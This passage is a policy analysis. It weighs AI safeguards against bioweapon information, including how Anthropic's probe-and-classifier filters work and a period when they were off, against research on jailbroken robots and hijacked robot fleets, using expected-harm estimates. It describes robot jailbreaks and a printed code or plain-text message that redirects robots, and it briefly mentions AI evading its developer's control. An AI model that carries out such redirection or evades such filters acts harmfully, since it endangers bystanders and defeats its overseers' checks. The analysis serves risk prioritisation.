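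In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey by the same institute. The institute asked 77 people to predict the result of the trial by Hong and colleagues, then surveyed most of them again once they knew the result. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a separate model, which combines historical cases with expert estimates and covers only attackers who act alone.

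| Assumption | Yearly chance of a large epidemic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI matches top virologists on the written test | 1.5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, with jailbreak protection and DNA screening | 0.4% | Forecasting Research Institute |
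| Baseline, after forecasters saw the trial's results | 0.2% | Parry and colleagues |
| A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | Parry and colleagues |
| Lone attackers only, baseline | 0.15% | GovAI |
| Lone attackers, if AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a complex virus and plan an attack | 1.0% | GovAI |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists and overestimated how much it would help novices. Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median forecast for the trial was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. People who thought a high test score would quickly lead to working viruses had reason to revise that view, and the median forecast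 of the risk then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

In the table, a fivefold uplift only slightly more than doubles the risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. This is consistent with the chain, in which laboratory skill is one of several stages. It also reflects what the forecasters counted, because Parry and colleagues include accidental releases in "human-caused", and no chatbot filter will stop a leak from a professional laboratory.

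The gap between each pair of figures gives a rough estimate of deaths. Reducing the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 percentage points, would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year at 100,000 deaths per epidemic. GovAI's scenario happens to add the same 0.85 points, but GovAI equates this with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths. Both scenarios assume much more uplift than anyone has demonstrated. If the safeguards on today's models withhold a fivefold uplift, the forecasts by Parry and colleagues imply that they prevent at least 400 expected deaths a year. If they withhold only the uplift measured in the 2025 trial, the benefit for novices is close to zero.

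Forecasters disagreed more than these ranges show. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The spread narrowed considerably after participants saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

### How the classifiers work, and what they cost

Anthropic's classifiers start from a set of written rules, which the company calls a constitution, about which biology is acceptable. Staff turn the rules into examples that train a small model to sort real requests. The line is hard to draw because legitimate work can involve dangerous material. The maker of a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin and blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. At first it used an extremely wide margin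 on Fable 5, blocking almost all biology, to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months.

The first version of the system, in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and needed a moderate amount of extra computing. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks in two stages to save work. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes an answer. If h is a list of those numbers and w a list of weights learned from examples, the probe's score depends on

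w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

and a high score marks the exchange as suspicious. This costs almost nothing. As United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* explains, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and only these go to a second classifier that reads both the question and the answer. The final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier.

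This design uses a fortieth as much computing as a classifier that reads every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests. Red-teamers spent just over 1,700 hours attacking it, roughly one person's working year. None of them found an attack that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. That is a high bar for a successful attack, since good answers to five of the eight would not have counted. The figures also come from Anthropic's own staff. Still, they suggest that the computing and testing are cheap for a company that trains frontier models.

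The safeguards hinder biologists much more than the average of one refusal in 2,000 suggests, because most of the traffic in that average has nothing to do with biology. Anthropic also applies broader safeguards to its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity, trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. After loosening the biology safeguards in August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. If a strong model would have helped find a treatment sooner, the delay also causes deaths, and none of the forecasts above subtracts those deaths.

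The company responds by vetting people. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical organizations to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but has looser restrictions. This hinders legitimate researchers less, but a credential doesn't establish what someone intends, as the case of the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in 2026 shows.

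A classifier also works only on the conversations it screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers. But a gap this large lasted eleven months at a company that had invested heavily in the classifiers, and a better classifier would not have closed it.

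### Whether open-weight models make the safeguards temporary

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, with no classifier and no account for a company to suspend. The best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones. An open-weight model may therefore explain next year what a closed model refuses to explain today, in which case the safeguards would only have delayed the harm. According to slides prepared for the California State Assembly, companies have repeatedly patched closed models after testers found dangerous answers, but nobody can patch a copy that someone has already downloaded.

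The objection probably now holds for one level of ability. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists twenty months ago, and if open-weight models are only some months behind, a model with that score is now free to download. The median expert raised their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.5% if AI reached that level. The forecast of 0.4% with safeguards is not very reassuring here, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to assume that frontier models had to stay closed. The trial by Hong and colleagues is more reassuring, because few novices made much progress with models of o3's generation, even with the classifiers off, as if they had downloaded the models.

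Defenders of the safeguards can reply that delay is valuable in itself. If a closed model gains an ability that would add 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk, and open-weight models catch up in six months, safeguards that work perfectly in the meantime prevent about 0.4 points of risk. That is more than 400 expected deaths if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. The benefit recurs with each more dangerous generation of models.

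This calculation overstates the benefit of safeguards, because a patient attacker can wait six months for the free model, and then the safeguards have only delayed the attack. The value of that delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Governments could use it to require DNA synthesis screening, which works no matter which model the attacker consulted. The attacker might also give up, or the police might notice them. If nobody uses the time, the delay does little to hinder a determined group.

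The case for delay is stronger at the higher threshold. Anthropic has not yet judged any of its released models able to replace a world-leading weapons expert, and the first model that can is likely to be closed. Safeguards would then give governments and other developers some months of warning before a free equivalent appeared, and developers of open-weight models could still decide not to publish theirs. Without safeguards, every customer would have access to the ability on the day of release.

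Open-weight models also limit what further work on classifiers can achieve. Attackers tend to take the easiest route, so once jailbreaking a closed model is more trouble than downloading a slightly weaker open-weight one, making jailbreaks even harder prevents only the harm that requires the closed model's extra ability. That difference in ability is largest just after a closed model makes a big leap, so an extra month of classifier work is worth most then and less as open-weight models catch up.

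## Do robot jailbreaks count as a catastrophic risk?

Under current rules, one jailbroken robot does not count as a catastrophic risk, but a thousand robots taken over together might. The label matters because AI companies reserve their strictest measures, such as holding back a model until its safeguards are ready, for a short list of dangers. Nearly all of these lists include biological weapons and almost none include robots.

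Companies publish these lists in policies called frontier AI frameworks, named for the most capable, or "frontier", models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and about a dozen companies now have one. The frameworks differ on how bad a harm has to be to be listed, and they also use other criteria.

### The tests in use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes what the companies' approaches have in common. The Forum argues that frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. The model has to create heightened marginal risk, which is similar to uplift. The harm has to be severe and large in scale, meaning many people badly hurt or tens of billions of dollars lost. The pathway to that harm has to be credible, even if it is unlikely. Finally, the harm has to strike at once or be hard to reverse, which leaves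 developers little time to react.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) expresses similar ideas as five criteria. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that the same attacker could not have done this at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI says it chose such strict criteria so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

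California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a much lower bar. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

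- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Governments have their own definitions of catastrophe, which cover all kinds of disasters. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a precedent, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The definition used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties or disruption without giving a number. An attack that killed 300 people could therefore be catastrophic under California's definition but not under the UK's or OpenAI's.

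### Which company policies mention robots

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It listed the ways each company thinks its AI could lead to serious harm. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Eleven of the twelve policies include biological or chemical weapons in some form. A few add AI that copies itself across servers, mass persuasion, or models that deceive their developers. None includes robots, even though Google DeepMind builds models for them. Not every company limits its list to mass death, since Nvidia's includes unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's includes insecure code.

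Three of the largest developers have revised their policies since METR's comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and leaves SB 53's definition to separate documents. Its table of thresholds mentions robotics, energy and weapons development among the fields where automated research could upset the balance of power between countries. That concern is about how fast someone could invent new machines, and has little to do with jailbreaking existing ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models, and doesn't mention robots.

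OpenAI's current framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also lists abilities that need more study, such as long-range autonomy. Neither list includes robots, though a model could reach the top biology threshold by running laboratory equipment without human help. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision that would better reflect the environments in which future models operate. The revision could cover robots, but the changes described in the paper concern monitoring, alignment and computer security.

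Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, is the exception. Under "physical autonomy", it describes AI that coordinates drone swarms or other groups of robots. It also describes AI that causes harm while running power grids, water plants or robots, either because it behaves maliciously or because someone attacked it. The framework gives large-scale death, injury or property damage as a sample outcome.

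Meta does not yet hold its models to a threshold for this outcome because it considers the available tests too immature. It suggests starting with a test in a simple simulator, such as having the model fly a drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture inside a house. Meta might rule out the danger if the model fails, or move on to a controlled real-world trial if it succeeds. The policy also lists robotics control among the new abilities that can require Meta to publish a fresh report on a model's risks.

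Meta's policy puts nuclear and radiological weapons in the same section as physical autonomy, and OpenAI also keeps them off its main list, though neither company thinks a nuclear attack would be a small harm. Meta says the main obstacle to building such a weapon is getting the materials, which a chatbot can't supply. So a company may leave a danger off its main list because it doubts that AI adds much to it, or because it doesn't know how to test for it.

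### One robot in a crowd

If someone jailbroke an unarmed robot dog or humanoid, like the ones researchers have attacked, and ordered it to run at people in a crowded railway station, it might injure one person or several before somebody stopped it.

The attack is credible, since researchers have already made real robots misbehave on command. The harm would be immediate but far too small to meet any of the definitions of catastrophic risk. Even under SB 53, a single unarmed machine would have to kill or seriously injure 51 people to qualify.

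It would also be hard to show that the AI added much, since someone standing in the same station could do as much damage with a knife. The best argument for novelty is that a jailbreak might let an attacker strike from another country, and OpenAI's "net new" criterion does depend on whether the same attacker could have done so before. That would increase the number of possible attackers but not the damage from any one attack.

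A jailbroken truck could hurt enough people to meet SB 53's threshold. But it would probably fail the "net new" criterion, because a human driver can do the same. In Nice in 2016, a man drove a truck into a crowd and killed 86 people. A robot carrying a bomb would probably fail the criterion too, because the attacker needs to obtain the explosive with or without AI.

### A thousand robots taken over together

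Suppose an attacker gains control of a thousand robots through a shared server and gives them all the same order. This fleet compromise could be large enough to cross some of the thresholds. The table divides each threshold by 1,000 to show how much harm each robot would have to cause on average. In the table, "thousands" means at least 2,000, and vague sums of money are treated the same way.

| Rule | Harm required | Average harm per robot |
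|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One person killed or seriously injured for every 20 robots |
| California's SB 53 | More than $1 billion in property damage | $1 million |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | More than one death |
| Frontier Model Forum | Tens of billions of dollars in damage | At least $20 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | At least two people killed or gravely injured |
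| OpenAI | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | At least $200 million |

SB 53's injury threshold looks within reach. If the robots are heavy enough to break bones, the attack might still qualify even if 950 of the thousand failed completely. The British and OpenAI thresholds are much harder to reach. The average robot would have to kill one person or gravely injure two while people nearby fled or tried to switch it off. Unarmed robot dogs almost certainly couldn't do that, but armed robots or a thousand vehicles might. The financial thresholds are also out of reach for ordinary robots, unless they work inside something extremely expensive or important, such as a power station.

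A hijacked fleet is more plausibly a new kind of threat than a single hijacked robot. In 2021, a person who wanted to attack a thousand places at once would have needed many accomplices. Even with the machines hijacked, someone would have had to steer each one or write a program that worked in a thousand different buildings. A capable model could let each robot find its way around and look for people by itself. This matches Meta's scenario, in which AI makes it much easier to turn machinery on people than it would be with human operators.

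How new the attack looks also depends on what the company compares it with. OpenAI compares it with what was possible in 2021, so a robot attack that was impossible then still counts as new however common such robots become. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative, which is to assess what one more model adds to existing dangers. Under that approach, the fleet attack would count as new today but might not later, once attackers can get the same abilities from free models. The Forum warns that judging each model this way can let the total risk gradually increase.

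The credibility of the fleet attack is harder to judge. Some software flaws let an attack spread from robot to robot, and some jailbreaks work on individual robots, but no one has publicly shown that the two can be combined to hurt people in many places. The Frontier Model Forum would include an unlikely pathway to disaster but warns against too much speculation. The attack doesn't currently meet OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable, because existing benchmarks don't estimate how many people a fleet could hurt.

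The fleet would meet the requirement for speed, but the robots stop when their batteries run out or their owner cuts them off. In a biological attack, a contagious disease can keep spreading after the attacker is in jail.

The companies' lists may already cover a fleet takeover as a kind of cyberattack. Meta's cybersecurity section covers attacks on computer systems that cause large-scale casualties, and a robot server could be one of those systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that Astra is the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Safeguards against that kind of hacking would also make it harder to use the model to seize a fleet.

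They would do less against an attacker who never hacks anything. The team at Black Hat redirected a robot dog with a printed code, and a message that many robots read during normal work might redirect them all. A filter designed to detect hacking could easily miss the attack because it consists of plain instructions. If fleet compromise is the reason to worry about robots, robot jailbreak research adds the most to companies' existing cybersecurity work by addressing this kind of attack.

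### Whether SB 53 covers a robot that obeys an attacker

Under SB 53, even a large enough attack counts as catastrophic only if the model's conduct is on the law's list. For a robot that attacks people, the most obvious match is conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. But a human attacker directs a jailbroken robot, so its conduct may not qualify.

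On a narrow reading, the attacker's involvement takes the robot outside the clause. A person chose the target and gave the order, which looks like human intervention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, fits this reading. It lists the clause under loss of control and calls the behavior "autonomous conduct". (It also sets its own line at more than 50 fatalities, without mentioning the serious injuries that the law counts.)

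On a broader reading, giving an order is different from overseeing how a machine carries it out. Meta's scenario for physical autonomy is worded almost the same as the law, but it covers devices "initially directed by a human" and then left unsupervised. That description would fit an attacker who sends a robot into a crowd and walks away, or someone who gives one order to a thousand robots, since nobody could supervise them all.

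The broader reading seems closer to the text, which is about whether anyone oversaw the conduct, not whose idea it was. Oddly, though, an attacker who guided the robot step by step would then be supervising it, so the incident might fall outside the clause even though the victims were just as badly hurt. A court could avoid this by deciding that oversight is "meaningful" only if it is meant to prevent harm.

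The clause on evading control might also apply in some cases. At Black Hat, the hijacked robot could ignore or delay its real operator's next instructions, which a court might describe as evading the user's control. That description fits less well when the attacker is the user and the robot obeys.

Many robots would be outside the law whichever reading prevailed. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a small model that runs on the robot itself almost certainly took far fewer. A manufacturer that uses a frontier model through an API hasn't trained one, so the duties stay with the model's developer. If attackers take control of the robots through an ordinary software flaw without involving the model, the model has not materially contributed to the harm.

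Even when the law applies, it mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. It doesn't require robots to be safe. Under the broader reading, a company such as OpenAI, whose models have controlled other companies' robots, would have to consider such attacks in its assessments.

### Harms that add up

Suppose robot jailbreaks seriously injure a thousand people a year in a thousand separate incidents. Under SB 53's definition, none of this would count as a catastrophe, while a single attack that seriously injured 51 people could. A company that set its priorities by this definition would rule out work on robot jailbreaks without considering the total number of injuries. The requirement that harm be instantaneous similarly excludes injuries that add up over years. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold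 gradually, and leaves them to its other safety processes.

The Frontier Model Forum replies that frameworks exist for risks that conventional risk management may not be able to handle. After a robot injures someone, its manufacturer can correct the software or recall the product before many more people get hurt, whereas an epidemic may spread too quickly for that kind of response. Frameworks can also require a company to stop developing a model, which would be a drastic response to a problem that a software update could fix. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* applies the same logic to persuasion, which the company now handles through rules for its products and investigations of misuse.

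This is a good reason to keep single-robot attacks out of the frameworks, provided that someone else deals with them. But the Frontier Model Forum itself notes that risk management in industries such as aviation is designed more to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse. A jailbreak is deliberate misuse, so the manufacturer's safety tests might not cover an attack that is also too small for the AI company's framework. Unitree's robot dog still had a known weakness two years after researchers reported it, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

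Companies also make exceptions to the rule against adding up small harms. Meta's policy counts large-scale loss from scams as a catastrophic outcome, since AI might run tens of thousands of fake accounts and cheat people one at a time. No single victim's loss is a catastrophe, but Meta counts the losses together because the same technology makes them all possible. A company could count robot injuries from a single jailbreak method in the same way. Google has instead added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier so far covers weapons and the risks of misaligned models, but Google says it may add other risks. A fleet attack that injured a few hundred people would suit this tier.

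The reply also doesn't settle how much effort robot jailbreaks deserve. It shows that most robot attacks don't call for exceptional measures, such as halting a model's development. But a company's next engineer could still prevent more harm by working on robot jailbreaks than on safeguards for dangerous information, because the thresholds don't measure how much harm one more engineer would prevent.

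SB 53's reporting rule could help with the counting. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering that loss of control of a frontier model has killed or physically injured even one person. From January 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office must give legislators a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. But a jailbroken robot may not qualify. Meta, for example, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't feasibly regain the ability to direct or shut down the AI, and someone can usually switch off a robot dog. If the state adopted that definition, a developer wouldn't have to report a robot that broke a bystander's leg on an attacker's orders, and the summary would omit the injury.

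## How can frequent small harms be weighed against rare large ones?

A threshold for catastrophe does not reflect how often a harm occurs. Risk analysts usually compare many separate injuries with one unlikely epidemic by calculating the expected harm of each, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected harm as ten certain deaths.

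Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, judge security measures this way with only four variables: the consequences of a successful attack, its likelihood, how much the measure reduces the risk, and what the measure costs. Leaving the cost until later and splitting the likelihood in two gives

harm prevented = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success × share prevented,

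where the last term is the fraction of the harm that the extra effort stops.

### Both sides in expected deaths

GovAI's model of lone attackers shows how the formula works for biological weapons. GovAI assumes that about three in ten million biologists with a doctorate would try to make an epidemic virus in any one year, and that a fifth of the attacks by people able to make one would take off. If AI coached people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the model implies one such attack about every 20 years:

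0.05 attacks a year × 0.2 = 0.01 epidemics a year.

GovAI estimates the resulting toll at 14,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 2,000 without such AI. Safeguards that removed AI's entire contribution would therefore prevent 12,000 deaths a year, or 86% of the total.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts directly for the yearly chance of an epidemic, without estimating the steps leading to one. The experts expected that chance to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched top virologists. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that rise would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. In a separate scenario, they expected safeguards to cut the chance from 1.25% to 0.4%, so the 0.4% shouldn't be subtracted from the 1.5%. That cut would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year, partly because of DNA screening.

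Nobody has measured how often people attack robots, so every robot number from here on is illustrative. Suppose there are two attempts a year for every 100,000 robots, half of them succeed, and one successful attack in ten kills someone. For a million robots, that makes

20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 death a year.

At that rate, a defense that stopped every attack would have to protect 850 million robots to prevent the same number of deaths as the 850 above. A guardrail that halved the harm, which is about what RoboGuard achieved in tests by other researchers, would have to protect 1.7 billion.

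| Estimate for the information safeguards | Deaths prevented per year | Robots needed if a defense stops every attack | Robots needed if it stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 850 | 850 million | 1.7 billion |
| The same, if the forecast is 100 times too high | 8.5 | 8.5 million | 17 million |
| Parry and colleagues, if the safeguards withhold a fivefold uplift | 400 | 400 million | 800 million |
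| GovAI, if the safeguards cancel AI's whole contribution | 12,000 | 12 billion | 24 billion |

These averages can mislead when the terms of the formula are correlated. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warns that a similar formula used to protect US infrastructure can misdirect resources, because correlated terms can reverse a ranking. Suppose a tenth of all robots are heavy enough that a successful attack always kills one person, and the rest are harmless. An attacker who picks a robot at random kills 0.1 people on average, as in the example above. An attacker who wants to kill will pick a heavy one, which raises the average to one death per attack and cuts the 850 million robots to 85 million.

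The assumption that matters most is that attackers take over one robot at a time. Imagine instead a fleet of 100,000 robots with a 1% yearly chance that someone seizes all of them, and one death for every ten robots seized:

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year.

Separate attacks on the same fleet would cause 0.1 deaths a year, a thousandth as many. Nine such fleets, with 900,000 robots in all, would cause more than the 850 deaths. But the result depends heavily on what the robots can do. One death for every ten robots is conceivable for cars but hard to believe for robot dogs, and at one death per thousand robots the expected toll falls to one death a year per fleet. So a funder worried about fleets learns more from finding out how many robots share a control server, and how much damage each robot could do, than from counting robots.

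### Where the next dollar does more good

These figures are totals, and the next dollar usually does less good than the earlier ones because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first.

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the budget prevents the same additional harm. Cotton-Barratt, who studied how to set research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that expected returns should often look roughly like this when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If a solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $2 million as between $10 million and $20 million, each doubling adds the same chance of finding it. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole research fields, which contain many problems of varying difficulty.

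If S is the yearly harm at stake, x is present spending and k is how easily money reduces the harm, then

harm prevented = k × S × ln(x) + a constant,

and the value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve,

marginal value = k × S / x.

When two problems are equally tractable, k cancels and the marginal value of each depends on its scale divided by what people already spend on it. If one problem is a hundredth the size of another and gets a hundredth of the money, the two have the same marginal value.

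Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on information-hazard safeguards and $1 million on robot jailbreaks (both figures are invented), and that doubling either budget would prevent a tenth of the deaths at stake. If information hazards put 850 lives at stake, doubling the safeguards budget costs $100 million and saves 85 people, or 0.85 per extra million dollars. If there are 8.5 million robots and they put 8.5 lives at stake, doubling the robot budget costs $1 million and also saves 0.85 people. The break-even number of robots therefore falls from 850 million to 8.5 million, even though the biological forecast is the same. The real budgets, which depend on how widely each field is defined, matter as much as the number of robots.

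*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organizations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. If returns are logarithmic and the problems are equally tractable, this is the best way to divide a whole budget, because it gives every problem the same ratio of harm to money. But a single new grant should go entirely to whichever problem is furthest below its proportional share, even if that problem is small, rather than be divided by the same rule.

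The tie also depends on the exact shape of the curve. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve to model grants by GiveWell, which recommends charities. On that curve, marginal value falls in proportion to spending raised to the power 0.375, so multiplying spending by 100 divides the value of the next dollar by only about 5.6. If both fields followed that curve and differed only in size, an extra dollar would do about an eighteenth as much good on the smaller problem as on the larger one.

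Tractability could also break the tie. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness, which is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources for a problem. The post treats a hundredfold difference in tractability as close to the limit for most problems, but a difference that large would still cancel the whole advantage of a hundredfold smaller budget. Robot defenses may currently be easier to improve than safeguards on dangerous information, since manufacturers haven't yet made some of the simplest fixes.

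An extra dollar can do very little when a field's budget is tiny. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that charitable work may have increasing returns, so that early money achieves less than later money. Robot jailbreak research could be like this if a team needs several real robots and a realistic simulator before it can test any defense properly. A grant that pays for half of this equipment would then prevent no harm until someone paid for the rest.

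### Injuries, abuse and surveillance

Counting only deaths favors safeguards on biological information, because most robot attacks would injure or frighten people without killing them. Suppose each death from a robot attack comes with 50 serious injuries, and each injury counts as a tenth of a death. A million robots would then cause the equivalent of six deaths a year instead of one, and the break-even number would fall from 850 million to about 142 million. The actual shift would be smaller, because a fair count would also include the many survivors an epidemic leaves ill.

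Weighing property damage against deaths also requires an exchange rate, and forecasters don't agree on one. In the AI-generated forecasts introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage count as equally severe, which values a death at $2.2 million. GovAI equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or about $8.3 million each. A robot that burns down an $8.3 million warehouse therefore does as much harm as one death at GovAI's rate and nearly four at the other.

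Abuse and surveillance are harder to put on a common scale. A person who hijacks a household robot can use its camera to watch a family for months, and an abusive partner can repeatedly use it to threaten the same victim. Counting each occasion as a separate minor incident leaves out the fear of living with the robot between incidents. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They tried to include such harms by defining five levels of severity across several areas, including privacy, social harm and the disruption of institutions. "Substantial" physical harm, for example, meant 1 to 99 casualties. But they concede that the same level may not be equally bad in every area.

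One can still test how much surveillance would matter. If people used robots to spy 100 times as often as to attack, and each case of spying counted as a thousandth of a death, spying would add the equivalent of one death per million robots, doubling the original total. If each case counted for ten times as much, the total would be 11 times the original. Adjustments like these lower the break-even number of robots to somewhere between tens and hundreds of millions. They are a strong reason to protect households, but on their own they probably can't raise the expected harm from robots to the level of the central biological forecasts.

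### How wrong the estimates could be

Forecasts of rare events are so uncertain that a single number gives a false impression of precision. GovAI's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, the central estimate would be 50,000, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000 deaths, with an equally wide range.

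Expert ratings of AI risks in general don't help much. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That is far above the epidemic forecasts of about 1% a year. But the category also includes hacking and autonomous weapons, so we can't tell whether the experts were more worried about pathogens or about armed robots.

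An article in Slate argues that terrorism is easier to quantify than officials admit, because decades of data show how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do, and insurers bet their own money on such estimates. That method works for bombings, but there are no past cases of an epidemic made with a chatbot's help, so estimates of that risk depend on judgment about people who have not yet tried.

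Doubt about the biological forecast reduces its weight less than one might expect. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that 850 deaths is right and an even chance that it is 100 times too high. The average is

0.5 × 850 + 0.5 × 8.5 ≈ 429 deaths a year,

about half the original figure, so robots would still have to number 429 million. To justify acting on the break-even figure of 8.5 million, the funder must be almost certain that the forecast is too high. And if there is even a 10% chance that it is ten times too low, the average with the other 90% on 850 rises to 1,615.

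A 1% chance that robot fleets are as vulnerable as in the example above would add one expected death a year for a fleet of 100,000 robots, ten times as many as separate attacks on the fleet would cause. Most of the expected harm from robots may therefore also come from an unlikely scenario that nobody has observed.

### Whether frequent harms correct themselves

Small accidents have one advantage over catastrophes, which is that people can learn from them. If robots injured someone every week, victims would sue, insurers would raise their prices, and engineers would have a record of what went wrong. Suppose robot attacks killed 100 people in the first year and the makers then halved the toll every year. The total over all future years would be

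100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 deaths,

compared with 1,000 over the first ten years alone if nothing changed. Research done in advance could save at most those 200 people, so an estimate that simply repeats the first year's toll would exaggerate its value.

The growth of the industry could cancel out the safety gains from learning. If each year the number of robots doubled and the makers halved the rate of deaths per robot, the number of deaths would stay at 100 a year.

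Learning from an attack requires that someone recognize it, that the manufacturer have a reason to fix the flaw, and that the fix reach robots already in people's homes. Any of these can fail. Unitree was slow to fix its robot dog, an abused partner may be afraid to report anything, and a household that doesn't know it is under surveillance can't complain. So outside researchers are likely to add most by studying harms that stay hidden, or flaws that a manufacturer has little reason to fix, because lawsuits and recalls won't address them.

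People can learn much less from epidemics than from frequent small harms, because the first epidemic could kill 100,000 people. But they can learn some things without any deaths, as when the trial by Hong and colleagues changed forecasters' minds.

Forecasters disagree about whether smaller disasters would give enough warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey in which the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Some thought that warning events would lead governments to require protections before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. But regulators would learn little from a power grid failure about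 how to stop someone from growing a virus. They might learn more about preventing attacks by robot fleets from a widely reported robot attack, provided that the first one was small.

### Whether a catastrophe deserves extra weight

Expected harm treats 100,000 deaths in one epidemic as exactly as bad as 100,000 deaths in separate accidents. Many people feel that the epidemic is worse, and one way to express this is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power slightly above one. With a power of 1.2, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts as

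100,000^1.2 = 1,000,000 deaths,

while a single death still counts as one. Robots would then have to number 8.5 billion to match the safeguards, ten times as many as before.

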